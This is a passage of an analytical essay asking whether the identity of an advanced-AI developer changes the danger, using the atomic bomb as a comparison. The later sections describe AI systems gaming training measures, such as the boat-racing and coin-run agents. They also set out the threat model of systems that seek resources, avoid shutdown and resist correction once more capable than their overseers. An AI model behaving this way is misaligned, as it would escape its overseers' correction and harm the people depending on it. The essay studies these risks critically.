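# Danger from a weapon's owner and danger from an uncontrollable system: does it matter who builds advanced AI?

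## The careful-builder claim and two kinds of danger

The careful-builder claim is an argument for building a technology that its own makers consider dangerous. It holds that someone will build the technology anyway, so it is better for a careful party to build it first. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the atomic bomb during the Second World War, justified their work with this argument, naming Nazi Germany as the other party. Today the claim comes mainly from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the bomb is a frequent comparison. In September 2026, Nautilus compared AI companies, which are racing one another and Chinese developers, to the American physicists who believed they were racing Germany.

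The parallel rests on the assumption that the danger of AI, like the danger of a bomb, depends mostly on who has it. If much of the danger comes from AI systems that their own builders cannot control, changing who builds them may matter much less than the comparison suggests.

### The claim as its defenders put it

Written out, the claim has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The technology is coming, whether or not we build it.
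2. Whoever builds it first will shape what happens next.
3. We are more careful than the others who would build it.

So we should build it.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic acknowledges that its position is peculiar because it is developing a technology that it thinks may be among the most dangerous in human history. The company calls this a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI will arrive anyway, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave that position to developers who care less about safety.

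The first premise is stated there as a condition. People who argue for it usually point to China. TheWrap reported that the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, opposed a bill to ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work), arguing that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does".

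Defenders hold the second premise in a dramatic form and a modest one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that his colleagues there saw the next year or two as the time when Anthropic and its competitors "decide the fate of humanity", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) presents the modest form. It argues that the most serious safety problems may arise only in systems near human level, which would mean that a developer far behind the frontier could not study them. It also acknowledges that safety research may speed up the dangerous technology.

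As for the third premise, Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, noted for the Associated Press that Anthropic has pitched itself as the more responsible of the leading companies since its founders quit OpenAI to start it in 2021.

Coxon gave the best-known outside description of this reasoning when he announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, after three years on training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His thread addressed why people who fear advanced AI go on building it. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes. Staff at Anthropic have, he wrote, but they expect no other company to behave responsibly and conclude that "they must do it themselves, despite the risk". Fortune (2026) paraphrased the theory a little more generously, saying that Anthropic's staff have the best chance of working out how to build such AI safely because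 no rival will be as responsible.

This is a critic's account. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead, which raises doubt about how honestly people arrive at the first and third premises. Still, his description fits the company's published statement closely enough to take it as fair. He disputes the conclusion, calling entry into the race "a hubristic gamble".

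### Owner danger and system danger

Owner danger is danger that depends on who holds a technology and what they choose to do with it. For example, a spare house key that is convenient to leave with a neighbour becomes a threat if a burglar gets it.

System danger comes from the thing itself, so it remains even when the owner means well. A gas heater with a cracked flue leaks carbon monoxide into the bedroom no matter how kind the family that owns it is.

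AI can pose both kinds of danger. Nautilus described an Anthropic report on foreign military laboratories that had tried to use Claude to build biological weapons, a clear case of danger from a weapon's owner. The magazine observed that the researchers who spoke up after Coxon's resignation seemed less worried about that than about AI that escapes human control and pursues goals no human gave it.

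Discussions of system danger in AI use the term alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not train it on. Those untrained situations are the harder part. A guide dog may stop at every kerb on the streets where it trained, but its owner also needs it to stop at the kerb in a city that neither of them has visited.

A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Something similar often happens in offices. When a call centre pays its staff for each call they close, they soon start hanging up on difficult customers, which nobody wanted. Nautilus describes an AI example in which OpenAI trained a model to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, and the model learned to spin in circles endlessly, hitting bonus targets without finishing a race.

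Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It is like a farmer's stubble fire jumping the ditch: he still wants the fire out, but that no longer affects whether it spreads.

Misalignment without loss of control is often just a nuisance, since anyone who sees the boat going in circles can switch off the game. The serious worry is a system that has unintended aims and that people cannot stop.

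### The swap test

The swap test is a way to tell the two kinds of danger apart by keeping the technology the same, changing who holds it, and asking how much of the danger changes.

If a rifle passes from a farmer who keeps it in a locked cabinet to a man who has been threatening his neighbours, the chance that somebody dies rises from slight to grave, even though the rifle is the same. Nearly all of the danger depends on who holds the rifle, which makes it owner danger. The rest comes from the rifle itself. If the safety catch is faulty, the rifle may fire when it is dropped, whoever drops it.

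Once a contagious pathogen has escaped from a laboratory and is spreading through a city, the remaining danger is system danger. The infection spreads at the same rate whether the laboratory belongs to a hostile army or a public health institute, because nobody controls the pathogen any more.

In the second case, the answer is less clear-cut a week earlier, when the pathogen was still in the freezer. A hostile army might release it on purpose, and a sloppy laboratory might leak it by mistake. A careful laboratory is less likely to do either. There are therefore two swaps to consider, a well-meaning owner for a malicious one and a careful owner for a careless one, and the careful-builder claim depends heavily on the second. How much that swap helps depends on what care can do. Checking the seals makes a laboratory much safer if good seals exist, but if nobody knew how to make a seal that held,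 the careful laboratory would be little safer than the careless one.

The test holds the technology fixed and changes who has it. That works for a rifle, whose owner did not design it, but an AI developer designs the system, so a different developer might build a different and perhaps better one. When applied to developers, the test should instead hold fixed what anyone currently knows how to build. If a known method yields a system that stays under control, a careful developer will use it and a reckless one may not bother. If there is no such method, both have to rely on the same inadequate techniques, though the careful developer may still notice trouble earlier or decide not to go on.

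### Older ways of sorting the danger

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that analysts usually divided AI's dangers into misuse, in which people use AI unethically (to make deepfakes for political disruption, for example), and accidents, in which AI systems cause harm by behaving in unintended ways. They thought this division left out a third kind of danger, which they called structural risk and which comes from the incentives and competition around a technology.

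One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

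Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risk by asking whose different behaviour would have helped. For misuse, it would have helped to change a malicious person's motives or access. For accidents, it would have helped if an engineer had been more patient, competent or cautious. For structural risk, they argue, changing one agent's behaviour would often leave the level of risk about the same. This approach is close to the swap test and adds two cautions to it.

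Misuse corresponds closely to owner danger, but the match between accidents and system danger is looser. Analyzing harm as an accident means looking for an engineer whose greater caution would have made it less likely, whereas system danger also includes cases where nobody's caution is yet enough. If replacing one holder with another leaves the danger unchanged, the technology itself may be dangerous, or the surrounding race may push any holder into the same risks. Finding out which is true requires looking at both the technology and the competitors.

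Also in 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He asked what would happen if we drew a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and distinguished four ways this could happen.

- Type-1: destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about. His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
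- Type-2a: powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so, as when whoever strikes first in a nuclear war comes out safe.
- Type-2b: a great many actors each do slight damage that adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- Type-0: the technology carries a hidden risk, and devastation follows inadvertently from its discovery. Here he imagines a physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter, an outcome that existing analysis gives a negligible chance.

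Unlike the first three, the last does not depend on people choosing to do harmful things, and it is the purest case of system danger on either list.

Bostrom then complicates the distinction with a hypothetical. Suppose the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear detonation would ignite the atmosphere and the oceans, and had known that ten more years of study would settle the matter. Its leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and they might have gone ahead. If the detonation had then ignited the atmosphere and the oceans, nobody would have intended the result, but rivalry would have led them to it. Bostrom counts this as Type-2a. He reserves Type-0 for bad luck, meaning cases in which the actors would have proceeded even if they had been able to coordinate.

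The colleagues Coxon describes are in the same position as those hypothetical leaders: they know of the risk but proceed because of what others would do. If they are right about the risk, the system itself is the danger, and rivals create the pressure to run it. People under that pressure experience it as the careful-builder claim.

Comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb can miss the distinction between danger from an owner and danger from an uncontrollable system. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities and ten differences, and consider the differences more significant. They note, for example, that AI, unlike the bomb, is general purpose, decentralized, often openly available and led by the private sector. Most of the differences concern who will get the technology and how hard it is to stop its spread, and none concerns whether AI would be safe with the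 right owner.

### The premise that gives way

The careful-builder claim is fairly sound when a technology's only danger comes from its owner. If the technology will be built and its first holder will largely decide how it is used, a careful first holder is better than a reckless one.

The first premise still holds when the danger comes from the system itself, since rivals may well press on. So does the second, though grimly, because a developer can shape the future by being the first to lose control. The third premise can be true and still not show that people will keep control. "More careful than the others" compares one company with another, whereas control depends on whether the company's methods are good enough for the system. A careful pilot is safer than a reckless one in a sound aircraft, but if the wing is cracked, care does little good in the air and helps mainly by leading the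 pilot not to take off.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, came close to saying this in his public reply to Coxon. According to TheWrap, he thought the company was doing what it could but admitted that it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, though he judged the risk from present models low. Even if he is right about Anthropic's effort, that effort is not a reason to build a superintelligence. Coxon's parting question to researchers, quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, was whether they want to start training one "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", which is an equally awkward question for every possible owner.

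In a 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that no one knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless, and it set out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but enough focused work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so they must not develop or deploy very advanced AI. The company said it should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. Read alongside this essay, Anthropic's "calculated bet" is a bet that alignment is achievable as well as that Anthropic will be more careful than other developers.

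A defender can answer that a careful developer might do more than put the technology to good use. It might find alignment methods that others then adopt, or produce evidence that persuades everyone to stop. This answer would reconnect the third premise to the conclusion, but only by adding a fourth premise, that the developer's care reduces system danger by more than its presence in the race increases it. Whether that is true is an empirical question, and showing that the company is sincere cannot settle it.

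We have to judge the careful-builder claim in a certain order. The first step is to establish where the danger lies, starting with the bomb, which has a long record, and then turning to advanced AI. Once we separate the owner's share of the danger from the system's share, we can calculate how much a careful builder reduces the total. The next step is to examine the evidence on whether careful developers build systems that obey. We can then ask what a careful developer should do while alignment is unsolved, including whether to pause, and what its rivals should do if loss of control would harm them all.

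## Where the atomic bomb's danger lay

A finished atomic bomb has no aims and does nothing to stop a technician from taking it apart. To use it deliberately, a government has to choose a target, and a crew has to load the bomb, fly it there and release it. With another government in charge of the same bomb, each of those decisions may be different. By the swap test, most of the bomb's danger came from its owner. But bombs can also go off by accident, and in 1942 some of the physicists planning the first one wondered whether it would ignite the atmosphere.

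### Whose bomb it was

The physicists who first pressed for an American bomb feared that Germany would build one. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts how Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin in 1938, discovered that a uranium nucleus can split, and how quickly other physicists saw that a runaway chain reaction might follow. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such a reaction might make a bomb possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Canada also had uranium, but there would have been no reason to send Roosevelt the same warning about Canada.

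Joseph Rotblat's case shows how much the reason for working on the bomb depended on who the rival was. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with the British team in early 1944. He had persuaded himself to work on the bomb because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he left, although the Allied bomb would be no less destructive than before.

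Changing the owner did not eliminate the danger, however. The Americans, whom nearly everyone at Los Alamos would have chosen over Hitler, dropped two bombs on Japanese cities and killed at least 150,000 people, by Nautilus' count. Whether or not they were right to do so, another owner, or the same owner with other advisers, might have decided differently, so this too was owner danger. In the wartime form of the careful-builder claim, "careful" had meant little more than "not Hitler". J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, came to think that this was not enough. When a government board asked him in 1954 when he had turned against the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds, he answered, "When it became clear to me that we would use any weapon we had."

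The hydrogen bomb, which its designers called the Super, uses the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse light nuclei, which releases far more energy than splitting heavy ones. Its chief promoter, Edward Teller, wrote to his fellow physicist Enrico Fermi on 31 October 1945 to answer the objections he expected. He said the Super's danger lay in "human behavior" and not in "physical nature". He also argued that if the Super was possible, people could at most delay it by some years. Galison and Bernstein quote the letter at the start of *In any light*, their history of the decision to build the weapon.

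Those two statements describe the conditions in which the careful-builder claim is strongest. Teller had a motive to see it that way, because he wanted to build the Super, but he was right about the physics.

Fermi came to disagree with Teller. Four years later, he and Isidor Rabi called the Super a danger to humanity through "its very existence" in a minority report to the Atomic Energy Commission, which Galison and Bernstein set beside Teller's letter. The reason they gave was that the weapon's destructiveness had no limit, so the danger they had in mind still depended on somebody deciding to use it, even though the phrase sounds like a description of system danger. In effect, they denied that any owner is good enough to hold such a weapon or the knowledge of how to make it. Two months before their report, the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly after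 four years. A careful first owner cannot control what the second one does, and this weakens the careful-builder claim even for a weapon whose danger comes almost entirely from its owners.

### The part that stayed in the device

Part of the danger was that a bomb could explode without anyone deciding to use it. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and three of its eight crew died. The breakup released the bombs much as a crew would have. One bomb's parachute opened, and it went through most of its arming sequence as it fell, but a switch that the crew had left at "safe" stayed there. The other bomb buried itself in a muddy field. Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of the bombs, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that one low-voltage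 switch had stood between the country and a catastrophe.

One could also argue that the safety system worked, since the switch was meant to prevent an accidental explosion and did. Jones objected that so much depended on a single part of a type known to fail.

The air force's good intentions did not protect the people in North Carolina living under that aircraft. In this respect the danger came from the device itself, but engineers were able to reduce it a great deal over the following decades.

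Weapon designers guarded against two kinds of accidental explosion. First, a fire or a bullet might set off the conventional explosive around the bomb's core. This explosive has to go off at many points almost simultaneously to squeeze the core evenly, so they designed weapons in which setting it off at one point would produce practically no nuclear yield. Second, a stray current might reach the detonators. Engineers enclosed the firing circuit in an insulated region and put "strong links" at its entrance, switches that close only on a pattern of signals that no accident is likely to imitate. They also built in "weak links", parts that a fire ruins early, so that the circuit stops working before the heat can make the strong links fail.

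In 1968 the Defense Department required that the chance of an unintended nuclear explosion be below one in a billion over a weapon's life in ordinary handling, and below one in a million in an accident such as a crash or a fire. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. The conventional explosive in several of the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium over the surrounding area, but neither crash caused a nuclear explosion.

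In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks, which keep a thief, an ally's troops or an officer acting alone from using a working bomb. The locks reduce the danger from a weapon's owner by limiting who can act as the owner.

Care reduced the risk of accidents because engineers understood the failure. They knew they had to prevent the core from being squeezed evenly, and they could trace how that might happen. They could burn, drop and crush components on a test range, with no nuclear material present, to find out which barrier failed. A failed test destroyed only a component. The bomb also could not look for ways around a barrier that had held in testing. A laboratory that skipped this work would have had more dangerous bombs, so replacing a careless owner with a careful one reduced the risk of accidents, even though neither owner wanted one.

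In 1955 the Army studied what risk of accidental detonation was acceptable, and Sandia followed with a report in 1957. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable nuclear risks* applies the Sandia report's criterion to deliberate use by the weapons' owners. By that standard, the risk of a full-scale nuclear war should be about 0.0005 per cent a year, or one war in 200,000 years. The analyst's preliminary estimate of the actual risk is at least 100 times higher, and possibly 1,000 times. The analyst grants that the criterion is open to question, and any estimate of the chance of nuclear war is less certain than an engineer's test measurements. Even so, a gap that large suggests that the officials who worried about accidents held the device to a far stricter standard than anyone held its owners.

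### Whether the air would burn

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer met with a small group of theorists at Berkeley. One of them was Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled Teller coming into the office and asking what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb exploded in it.

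Air is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei normally stay apart because both carry a positive charge, but at a high enough temperature they move fast enough to collide and fuse, which releases energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air to the same temperature, its nuclei would fuse too, and the reaction might spread around the planet.

No change of owner makes any difference to a danger like this. A German bomb and an American bomb of the same design would heat the same air to the same temperature. Even the worst owner would have shared the loss, and he seems to have noticed. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the memoir of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with certainty and had got no final answer. Hitler, Speer wrote, was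 "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star. (The worry had no bearing on the fate of the German bomb. As Nautilus explains, German scientists doubted that they could deliver one in time to affect the war.)

Bethe examined Teller's question and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, a theorist with a gift for calculation. In Time's *The Work of Many Men*, Teller credits Konopinski with proving, during the Los Alamos years, that the Super could not ignite the atmosphere or the ocean. The fullest written argument is Los Alamos report LA-602, which Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin finished in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb. The people at the test therefore relied on earlier and rougher versions of the reasoning.

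LA-602 is at bottom an energy budget. A fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses, so the three physicists compared the gain from fusion with the loss to radiation at every temperature. They gave the name "safety factor" to the ratio:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

If it stays above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out wherever it starts.

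They began with the gain. The other main constituents of air are more stable than nitrogen and have less energy to give, which made nitrogen meeting nitrogen the reaction to fear. For each nitrogen nucleus, the energy gained per second is

½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. The cross section σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is the speed at which they approach each other, and the brackets mean an average over the speeds in a gas at the given temperature. Q is the energy that one fusion releases. The factor of one half is needed because each pair of nuclei would otherwise be counted twice.

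In 1946 nobody had measured σ for nitrogen. The authors made it their policy to deal with such gaps by "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable", and they did so in several places:

- They supposed that nuclei fuse whenever they touch. This makes σ equal to the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns. (A barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, roughly the area of a large nucleus seen head-on.)
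- At low speeds the electric repulsion keeps most nuclei from touching, and a standard formula for quantum tunnelling gives the fraction that get through. The authors used the formula in one version of the calculation. In a second version they ignored the repulsion and kept the 2 barns at every speed.
- They gave every fusion an energy of 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), which is what the pair releases when it rearranges into magnesium and a fast helium nucleus. Many fusions would take other courses and release less.
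- They first let all of that energy stay where the fusion produced it, as if none of the fast fragments flew off into cold air.

The paper then calculates how fast the heated air loses energy. In air this hot, the electrons have separated from their atoms. Fast nuclei pass energy to these electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Cold air is transparent to the X-rays, so the energy escapes for good. Because the energy must pass through the electrons to escape, they stay cooler than the nuclei. For each temperature of the nuclei, the paper finds the electron temperature at which the electrons gain energy as fast as they radiate it, and uses this to calculate the rate of loss.

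At lower temperatures the losses are thousands of times greater than the gains, because hardly any nuclei get close enough to fuse. As the temperature rises, more of them do, and the safety factor shrinks. It reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, just beyond 10 MeV, which is more than a hundred billion degrees. The abstract describes this decline as disquieting. A factor of 1.6 means that the worst case the physicists could construct fell less than 40 per cent short of the energy it needed.

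A bomb would have to heat a large ball of air to that temperature, because the helium nuclei from each fusion would fly out of a small one and take their energy with them. They travel about 57 metres through air, so the paper used a ball with that radius. To bring it to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to split every atom in well over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into heating the air. The paper estimated that in practice at most 1 per cent would. Allowing for that loss, the Trinity bomb, which split about a kilogram, fell short by a factor of something like a hundred million.

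The bomb's heat might also raise clouds of steam from the sea, and the hydrogen nuclei in steam can react with nitrogen. The physicists found that this could not add enough to matter. A bomb that burned deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, might heat the air more efficiently than a fission bomb. But in a ball of air big enough to be dangerous, the X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy, a loss that the factor of 1.6 leaves out.

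The report concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread. But it mentions a "distant possibility" that some more complicated kind of burning could keep itself going, and adds that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

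Physicists later did some of that work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, using an accelerator built in the early 1950s to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). For security reasons, nobody told the young physicists who ran it why the government wanted the measurements. Fusion turned out to be less likely than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the planet would take an ocean with twenty times its actual share of deuterium and a bomb of twenty million megatons.

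LA-602 was right, and its answer could be trusted before anyone had the measurements. The value of σ was unknown, but a nucleus presents only so large a target, and a smaller σ would make ignition harder. The rest of the argument relied on electric repulsion and radiation, two of the best-understood subjects in physics. The theory identified the quantities that mattered and the direction in which an error in each would push the result. That made it possible to set a limit without knowing the exact values, and nobody has a comparable calculation for advanced AI.

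### Slavery or the final curtain

Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory and was then Oppenheimer's superior, heard about the danger before calculations had ruled it out. Oppenheimer thought Teller's question so serious that he took a train to Michigan, where Compton was on holiday, to discuss it with him. Teller later said, in an interview recorded by Web of Stories, that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb's designers a separate laboratory.

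The public learned of the conversation in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. In a passage reprinted by Inside Science, Compton told her that slavery under the Nazis would be preferable to a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the figure was slightly less.

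The threshold is hard to believe. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had not seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, so the fear was "still spooking in his mind" years later. LA-602 contains a ratio of losses to gains but no probability. The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan's addendum gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of the original figure.

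The remark about slavery is better supported. Nautilus questions how much of an interview Buck conducted, because many of Compton's sentences in the published version repeat his 1956 memoir nearly word for word. But that repetition makes it more likely that the sentences express what Compton thought.

There is also reason to be slightly less certain than Bethe was. Wiescher and Langanke write that nobody could call ignition impossible before Trinity, because the relevant reactions had not been measured. In his October 1945 letter to Fermi, Teller himself conceded that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with the Super, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Asked in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* whether any bomb could be powerful enough to burn the atmosphere, Wiescher said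 he thought the air was too thin, but that "the limits were luckily never tested". Compton was therefore entitled in 1942 to ask physicists to establish that ignition was "simply impossible", although none of this makes the danger real.

Compton's remark about the Nazis contradicts the careful-builder claim, although he had good reason to accept it. The bomb's ordinary danger depended on who had it, and the Allies had to build it first because Hitler could not be allowed to have the only one. But Compton thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk igniting the atmosphere.

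The reason is that the rival enters only one side of the comparison. Suppose that testing the bomb carries a chance p of killing everyone, and that not building it carries a chance q of a German victory. Building makes sense if

p × (the loss of everyone) < q × (the loss under German rule)

The right-hand side would be smaller for a milder enemy than Hitler and larger for a worse one, but only up to a point, because life under a conqueror, for those who survive it, is not worse than the death of the whole population, conquerors included. The left-hand side does not depend on the enemy, so once p is more than tiny, no enemy is bad enough to justify the test.

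A threshold for p, the chance that the bomb kills everyone, makes sense only because the danger from a rival matters again when p is tiny. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all corresponds to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Many wartime leaders would have accepted that to keep Hitler from having the only bomb. Someone who also counts the generations that would never be born will set the threshold much lower. Either way, someone has to choose a threshold, and it is useful only if there is a way to work out p.

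Compton weighed Nazi slavery against the end of mankind as though an American refusal would have prevented the end. If ignition had been a real danger, a German test would have carried the same risk as an American one, so refusing would only have helped if the Germans refused as well. Building the bomb first would have gained the Americans nothing, but sending Berlin a convincing calculation of the danger might have saved everyone. States competing over AI face the same difficulty.

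According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed that they had to press ahead because the Germans might be working on a bomb, and that they would try to quantify the danger as they went. This decision was more defensible than it looks. Enriching uranium and casting explosives could not ignite the air, so the whole danger lay in the first detonation, which was then three years away. The physicists could keep building while they calculated, and could still have stopped before the test if they had found the danger too great.

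### Castle Bravo

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics but not a nuclear specialist, raised the fear again in early 1946, when the United States was preparing to explode an atomic bomb under water. He wrote to Bethe that even the best human intellect lacks the imagination to foresee what may happen when people push far into new territory. He added that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He was wrong about the water, but his general worry that experts can calculate correctly and still leave out something important proved right eight years later.

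On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Physicists had estimated its yield at about six megatons, according to *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, but the bomb produced fifteen.

The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. The designers were counting on one form of lithium, lithium-6, which breaks into helium and tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium is a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. Most of the lithium in the bomb was another form, lithium-7, which the designers assumed would be inert. But a fast enough neutron also breaks up lithium-7, producing tritium and releasing another neutron. The bomb therefore had far more fuel than its designers had counted on, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium in its casing.

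Fallout came down on inhabited atolls to the east and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died within months.

These were some of the best weapons physicists in the world, and they had every incentive to get the number right. Their mistake was an omission, and LA-602 contains one too. Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 leaves out the reaction in which the bomb's neutrons turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon, which doubled the share of that carbon in the air over the years of testing. This reaction had no bearing on whether the air would burn, but pessimistic assumptions about the reactions on a list give no protection against one that is missing. Physicists had also erred in the other direction. Bethe told Horgan that the theorists who met at Berkeley in 1942 had expected an atomic bomb to ignite liquid deuterium quite easily, but this turned out to be very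 hard.

Castle Bravo gives a rough idea of how large such errors can be. Its yield was two and a half times the prediction. The two calculations measure different things, but if LA-602 had been wrong by as much in the dangerous direction, its safety factor of 1.6 would have fallen below 1. Ignition was safe to dismiss because of the paper's other argument, that a bomb would have needed a hundred million times more energy to heat enough air. An error like Bravo's would have left that gap almost unchanged.

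## Where advanced AI's danger lies

There is no calculation for advanced AI like the energy budget that ruled out a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere. The argument that AI's danger lies in the system itself has four steps, some better supported than others.

1. Developers choose how to train a system, but they do not choose the aims it ends up with.
2. Good behaviour in training fits many different aims.
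3. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with most of those aims.
4. A system more capable than its overseers can resist correction.

If all four steps hold, people lose control of a system whose aims they did not intend. No step mentions who built it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the strongest form of the argument. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The condition about methods holds fixed what anyone knows how to build, as the swap test for developers does, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that changing the developer would then make no difference.

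Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a similar argument but do not treat the outcome as certain. They cite Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

### Aims that nobody wrote

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes as sets of numbers called weights, often billions or trillions. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network scores better on some measure. Developers choose the data and the measure, but they do not write the weights and cannot yet reliably read a system's aims from them. Aguirre compares the attempt to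 looking for thoughts inside a living brain.

Sometimes the measure is a poor stand-in for what the developers want, as it was for the boat that circled for bonus points. Even a good measure is incomplete, because training rewards what a system does regardless of why it does it. Rendall and colleagues note that the reason is largely unknown.

This first step assumes that advanced AI will have aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, think that even current systems can have goals in some sense. They reply to doubters that developers have strong incentives to build agents, systems that pursue goals on their own. For example, an assistant that books a whole trip is worth more than one that only suggests hotels. A system also need not be conscious to have aims. A chess program's plan to trap a queen works whether or not the program experiences anything.

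Developers may still influence aims that they cannot set directly. Dog breeders cannot set a puppy's temperament directly, but they get gentler dogs by choosing the parents. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that developers' influence will fall short.

### What good behaviour leaves open

A trainee cashier who never steals while the manager stands at the till may be honest or just afraid of her. She cannot tell which until she leaves the shop.

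Langosco and colleagues found a simple version of this problem in 2022. They trained an AI agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level, so running to the coin and running to the end earned the same score. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

Greater intelligence would help a system understand what its developers wanted, but it would not necessarily make the system want the same thing. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, commenting on its review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, illustrates this with an example that Yudkowsky also uses. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people who learn this do not start trying to have as many children as possible, and very few men start donating to sperm banks at every opportunity.

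That a system could have many different aims is weak evidence that it will have a bad one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that most possible goals of a powerful system would be bad for people, because people need very specific conditions to flourish. But training does not pick goals at random, so this does not settle the matter. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward conduct that people approve of, which may make some aims much more likely than others.

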